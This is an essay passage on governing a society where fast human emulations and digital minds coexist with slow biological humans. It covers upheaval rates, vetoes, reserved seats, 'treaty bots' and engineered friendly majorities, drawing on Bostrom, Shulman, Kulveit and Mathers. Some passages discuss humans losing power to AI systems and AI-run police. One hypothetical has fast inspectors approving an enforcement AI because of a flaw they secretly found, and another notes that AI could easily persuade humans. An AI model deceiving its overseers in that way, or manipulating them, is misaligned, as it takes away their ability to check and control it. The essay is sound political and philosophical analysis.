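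Kulveit and colleagues describe how elections might continue but decide little. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and eventually what the existing laws were. Police forces would no longer need human officers, who might refuse an order, and could stop protests before they grew. The state could tax machines to pay humans an income, but humans would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Emulated police officers would remember being human and could still refuse orders, but a government could copy the officer least likely to refuse.

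Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In his view, they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe with hardly anyone fighting back. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, arguing that companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence the law and public opinion, which makes resistance harder.

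Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but the difference in speed would make it harder for them to succeed. If humans took six months to organise a protest movement, a fast government would have 500 subjective years to prepare for it. However, Jedlička also argues that people react to an expected technology before it arrives. Humans would be in a much stronger position if they organised before emulations existed.

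### Too much history in one lifetime

Wars and revolutions could still ruin humans whose votes were secure. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations remain as frequent as they have been historically, but on digital rather than human timescales, humans would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal lifespan.

Historical data suggest how quickly constitutions might change around slow humans. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. *Well constituted constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007), which describes the same project, gives averages of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. If emulations running at 1,000 times human speed replaced constitutions as often in their own time, half would last less than a week in human time. A human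 with 60 years left to live could expect to live under about 2,200 constitutions if the risk of replacement stayed constant.

Other institutions would fare little better. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper on contact with alien civilisations, estimates that past human civilisations lasted 336 years on average, though it warns that its sample isn't representative. At 1,000 times the speed, that would be about four months in slow humans' time. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) uses a data set of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, about one every 1.9 years. At 1,000 times the speed, a new war would start more than once a day.

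Most people survive a new constitution or a distant war with their savings intact. What matters is how often an upheaval ruins a particular person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has one serious upheaval per century of its fastest citizens' time, and that each has a one in ten chance of killing a given human or taking everything they own. If *s* is the fastest citizens' speed factor, the human's chance of escaping ruin for 60 calendar years is

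*chance = e^(−0.06 × s)*

| Speed factor of the fastest citizens | Expected upheavals in 60 calendar years | Human's chance of escaping ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 94% |
| 10 | 6 | 55% |
| 100 | 60 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 600 | practically zero |

In the last case, a human would have a 90% chance only if ruinous upheavals came no more than about once in 570,000 subjective years, which is longer than our species has existed. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

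The argument depends on the assumption that upheavals happen more often when people think faster, and there is some evidence against this. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that wars between states began at a roughly constant rate from 1823 to 2003. The world's population grew about sixfold in that time, so the number of wars evidently doesn't rise in proportion to the total years lived by all people. Wars may depend on things that take calendar time, such as harvests, troop movements and weapons production. But nobody in those years could think much faster than their ancestors, so the data provide little evidence about what faster thinking would do.

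Even if 99% of upheavals kept their usual rate per calendar year, speeding up the causes of the other 1% by 1,000 times would produce about 11 times as many upheavals overall, and the human's chance of escaping ruin would fall from 94% to 52%. Bostrom and Shulman also give a reason to expect more attacks. An attacker who replaces a digital population can keep the hardware and all the income it produces, whereas an army that massacres a human population destroys the country's production.

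### When slow citizens rule fast ones

Too much protection for humans could instead deprive the emulations of their say. With equal votes, the million humans in the example state could govern the 10,000 emulations for as long as they liked. A human who voted from the age of 18 to 78 would help to govern them for 60,000 subjective years, or more than 1,700 generations of 35 years. Jefferson objected to the dead ruling the living. The emulations' rulers would be alive, but they might not yet have got round to changing a law that dated from before anyone the emulations knew was born.

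Humans could harm emulations by accident. Suppose a human parliament passes a safety law that unintentionally stops emulations from changing employers. Journalists notice within a week, a committee investigates, and parliament repeals the law after six months. That is quick by human standards, but the emulations would have spent 500 subjective years, about 14 generations, under that restriction.

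Deliberate wrongs take longer to correct. The Fifteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution gave Black men the vote after the Civil War. Blodgett-Ford recounts how Southern states then spent a century using poll taxes, literacy tests and residency requirements to make it nearly impossible for them to vote. If humans took as long to honour emulations' existing legal right to vote, emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would wait 100,000 subjective years.

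Human voters would also have power over how long emulations lived. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead to "obsolete" digital minds being frequently deleted and replaced with more productive ones. Many would then die soon after they began, though they could have lived for a very long time, which Shulman and Bostrom think might give them an especially strong claim to resources. If most emulations earned barely enough to exist, as Hanson expects, a tax that raised their running costs by 5% would end some of their lives and force others to slow down, losing nearly 50 subjective years in every calendar year.

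Emulations could go on strike, and humans would notice within seconds. But an emulation that kept running during the strike would lose 2.7 years' pay each calendar day, and one with no savings couldn't afford to stay conscious that long. It could pause instead, but its employer might then run a copy of someone more willing to work. A court that could suspend a law within hours would help emulations more than a strike, as would self-government on matters that concern only them. Anything that lets humans block change could also keep wrongs against emulations in place, so a good protection for humans must leave emulations a way to correct those wrongs.

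### Rights, seats and vetoes

Entrenching a right makes it harder to repeal than an ordinary law. For example, the constitution could require three-quarters of parliament to approve any repeal in two votes, ten calendar years apart. Courts would enforce the right by striking down laws that violated it. Fast emulations would experience those ten years as 10,000, so entrenching a special human privilege would be very hard on them. Entrenching every citizen's right to vote would protect both groups.

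Courts can fail to enforce such a right. The Fifteenth Amendment remained in the Constitution throughout the century when Southern states evaded it, but the Supreme Court accepted the methods they used. In the two weeks that a human's lawyer was away, a court of fast judges could reinterpret the human's right through what they experienced as 38 years of careful case law. Replacing the constitution could also end the right. Elkins and colleagues found that social and political crises endanger constitutions, although good design can make constitutions much more durable. Entrenched rights may therefore fail during the upheavals that humans have most reason to fear.

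Reserved seats would guarantee humans a share of parliament however many emulations there were. Election officials would enforce this by keeping a separate roll of biological humans. New Zealand has had reserved seats for Māori since 1867, but it kept the number at four until the 1990s even as the Māori population grew many times over. With 30 seats out of 100, humans would lose every vote on which the emulations agreed. If the emulations split 36 to 34, the humans would decide the result. Reserved seats would therefore give humans little protection on questions that united the emulations, such as whether to tax human pensions. Parliament could also hand important decisions to agencies with no reserved seats.

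A human veto would protect pensions better. As with a double majority, no law on certain subjects could take effect without approval from a human chamber. Courts and officials would enforce the veto by refusing to apply unapproved laws. If parliament sent the chamber 143 laws a day, members working eight hours a day would have less than three and a half minutes for each. They would have to approve most of them unread or block them all. They could use AI advisers, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AI systems might persuade humans easily, and suggest giving people "guardian AIs" to check what other systems tell them.

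A veto also can't force anyone to act. The human chamber could block a law that closed human hospitals, but it couldn't make a fast ministry repair a hospital's power line. Kulveit and colleagues expect most rules that limit AI influence to be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may become richer and more powerful than those that keep it.

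### Treaty bots

Humans who doubted that emulated officials would obey the courts might want a "treaty bot", Bostrom and Shulman's term for an AI system that permanently enforces a treaty, constitution or law. Its makers could copy it exactly, so every copy would have the same commitment, but for many tasks it would need at least human-level abilities. To protect human votes, a treaty bot might control the power supply to government computers and shut it off if parliament cancelled an election.

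Both sides would need to trust the bot. They could build it together so that both understood it, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Alternatively, humans, as the less sophisticated side, could design the bot and emulations could inspect it. Humans would then know that emulations hadn't hidden anything in it. This would work only if humans could design a capable enough bot.

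The second method has another weakness when the inspectors are so much faster. Emulations given a calendar month to inspect the design would have 82 subjective years to find an honest mistake. They could then approve the bot because of the mistake and tell nobody.

A treaty bot could also make a bad treaty permanent. Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could permanently enforce minority rights or tyranny, and they advise against making too many permanent choices early. Suppose the first treaty barred emulations from owning land. Ten calendar years later, the bot would still enforce the ban, even if both sides regretted it. An amendment procedure would help, but anyone who gained control of it would also control the bot.

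### Creating a friendly majority

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people might create a supermajority of digital minds who live very good lives and want to preserve an arrangement that protects humans. These minds would enforce the arrangement themselves, including when they designed the next generation. Humans' small share of the vote wouldn't matter much, because most other voters would want them to be safe.

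Building voters loyal to humanity would be manufacturing votes, even if for a good cause. A company that could build them could presumably also build voters loyal to itself, so the state would have to control who built such voters, and humans would have to control the state until the work was finished.

Support for human rights would also have to last. Suppose everyone runs at 1,000 times human speed and supports human rights at first, a generation lasts 35 subjective years, and 99.9% of supporters' successors are also supporters, with nobody else converted. Supporters would fall below half of the population in about 24 calendar years. Making every new citizen an exact copy of an early supporter would prevent this, but it would also prevent the electorate from learning anything across generations.

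Emulations might do worst under this arrangement. Hanson expects them to be hard to redesign, so the friendly majority would probably consist of other digital minds. Emulations would then be a minority, and nobody would have designed the majority to protect them.

### Why a share of resources doesn't secure a vote

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise over resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. If only total well-being matters, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, it might be at least 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so rich. Both sides could reasonably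 prefer the split to a gamble on getting everything or nothing.

If the economy doubled every month, as in Hanson's forecast, it would grow 10,000-fold in just over 13 months. A 0.01% share would then be as large as the whole economy was at the start. But Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that Shulman and Bostrom never properly explain the 90% figure. Presumably they think extra wealth does less for people who already have plenty. Mathers notes that Bostrom once suggested there might be new, expensive ways for humans to live much better lives, in which case they could lose a great deal by not having the other 99.99%.

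The value of a small share also depends on which resources people divide. If eight billion humans shared 0.01% of the Earth's land, they would have less than two square metres each. Shulman and Bostrom have in mind vastly greater resources, most of them in space. In their later list of propositions, they suggest several minimum shares for humanity. They think the case for guaranteeing everyone a fantastically good life is stronger than the case for giving existing humanity about 10% of all accessible wealth and natural resources.

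Even a 10% share wouldn't secure humans a vote. A parliament that humans had no say in could tax that share, stop sending police to protect it, or change property law. Shulman and Bostrom say it is harder to stop one side from trampling the other after the deal than to describe a future in which both do well.

Humans' small share of all resources, 0.01%, offers them some protection, because digital minds as a whole would gain almost nothing by seizing it. But a small faction that controlled 0.1% of all resources would become 10% richer by taking the humans' share. Humans could spend their wealth on lobbying, but digital minds would have 9,999 times as much to spend.

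### Would special protection for humans be fair?

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discriminating in favour of humans would be like believing in racial supremacy. They answer that some digital minds may differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, so treating them differently from humans needn't be prejudice. But this defence doesn't apply to emulations, whose minds would be very similar to ours.

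States already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, and humans might claim a similar right to favour their own community. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this community would include digital minds working as administrators, advisers and assistants, who might be closer to us than strangers on the other side of the world. Fast emulations could also make the same argument for favouring one another over humans, and it would be just as strong if they spent nearly all their time together.

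Shulman and Bostrom's defence compares humans with minorities that many people think it acceptable to protect at considerable expense: the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. None of these groups gets extra votes. Elderly and disabled citizens have one each, and by convention the King doesn't vote. So the comparison is a good argument for spending money on humans, but not for giving them a veto.

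Shulman and Bostrom worry that rapidly multiplying digital minds would exhaust a universal basic income unless the state treated them unequally or limited their reproduction. Mathers replies that many countries pay disability benefits, and few people consider this unfair to everyone else. The state could similarly pay humans more because they need more to survive. He also points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to support.

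Mathers also objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the number of digital minds with how efficiently each turns resources into well-being. The distinction matters for voting too, because a million emulations may have a million claims to a vote without any one claim being stronger than a human's. He also thinks the principle of substrate non-discrimination has a misleading name, because it covers only minds with the same conscious experience. Some philosophers hold theories that seem to imply that only biological neurons can be conscious, and a parliament that believed this could deny emulations every right without breaking the principle.

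It is also unclear whether the consent of the friendly majority's members would be genuine. People accept that parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but many would object if parents did this by editing their children's genes. Shulman and Bostrom see two possible differences with digital minds. There may be no natural default, since programmers must give a new mind some preferences, and a carefully designed mind might have no hidden desires that conflict with the ones its makers chose.

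Neither difference helps with emulations. The original person's preferences are an obvious default, and an emulation would have all of that person's other desires too. Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious in their later list, where they warn that informed consent may not protect digital minds if someone has engineered that consent, or if one unusually compliant mind copies itself into an enormous exploited underclass. The second danger doesn't require redesigning a mind, because a government could find the emulation most devoted to humans and fill the electorate with its copies.

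### Could humanity choose not to create such minds?

Humans could avoid many of these problems by never creating minds that would demand a vote. In 2025, people discussing digital minds online distinguished self-determining minds, which want freedom and rights, from willing servants, which are content to be property. Human emulations would be self-determining because they would keep the desires of the people they were copied from. A ban on creating such minds is possible, since many countries restrict human cloning and some have restricted nuclear power or genetically modified food.

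But a ban would be hard to maintain. Some people would want to live longer as emulations, or to bring back dead relatives, and wouldn't accept a copy that had no wish to be free. Developers might create self-determining minds by accident if AI systems with long-term goals came to value their own independence. Willing servants might change their values over time, and some people would think it wrong to create someone who wanted to be owned. Humans might even lose political control by giving digital minds the vote out of sympathy.

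Philosophers also disagree about whether a ban would be a moral loss. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar, who argued that we have reason not to create "posthumans" whose needs might outweigh our own. One argument for this view is that we have duties only to people who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom object that we would then have no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers replies that someone can care about future people and still think that creating extra happy people is neutral.

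His reply seems right, so a state could refuse to create emulations without denying that it would have duties to any that existed. It would still need a plan for the first emulation made illegally or sent from abroad. Deleting it would kill someone with a human's memories, while letting it stay without a vote would create the second-class citizen that the ban's supporters hoped to avoid.
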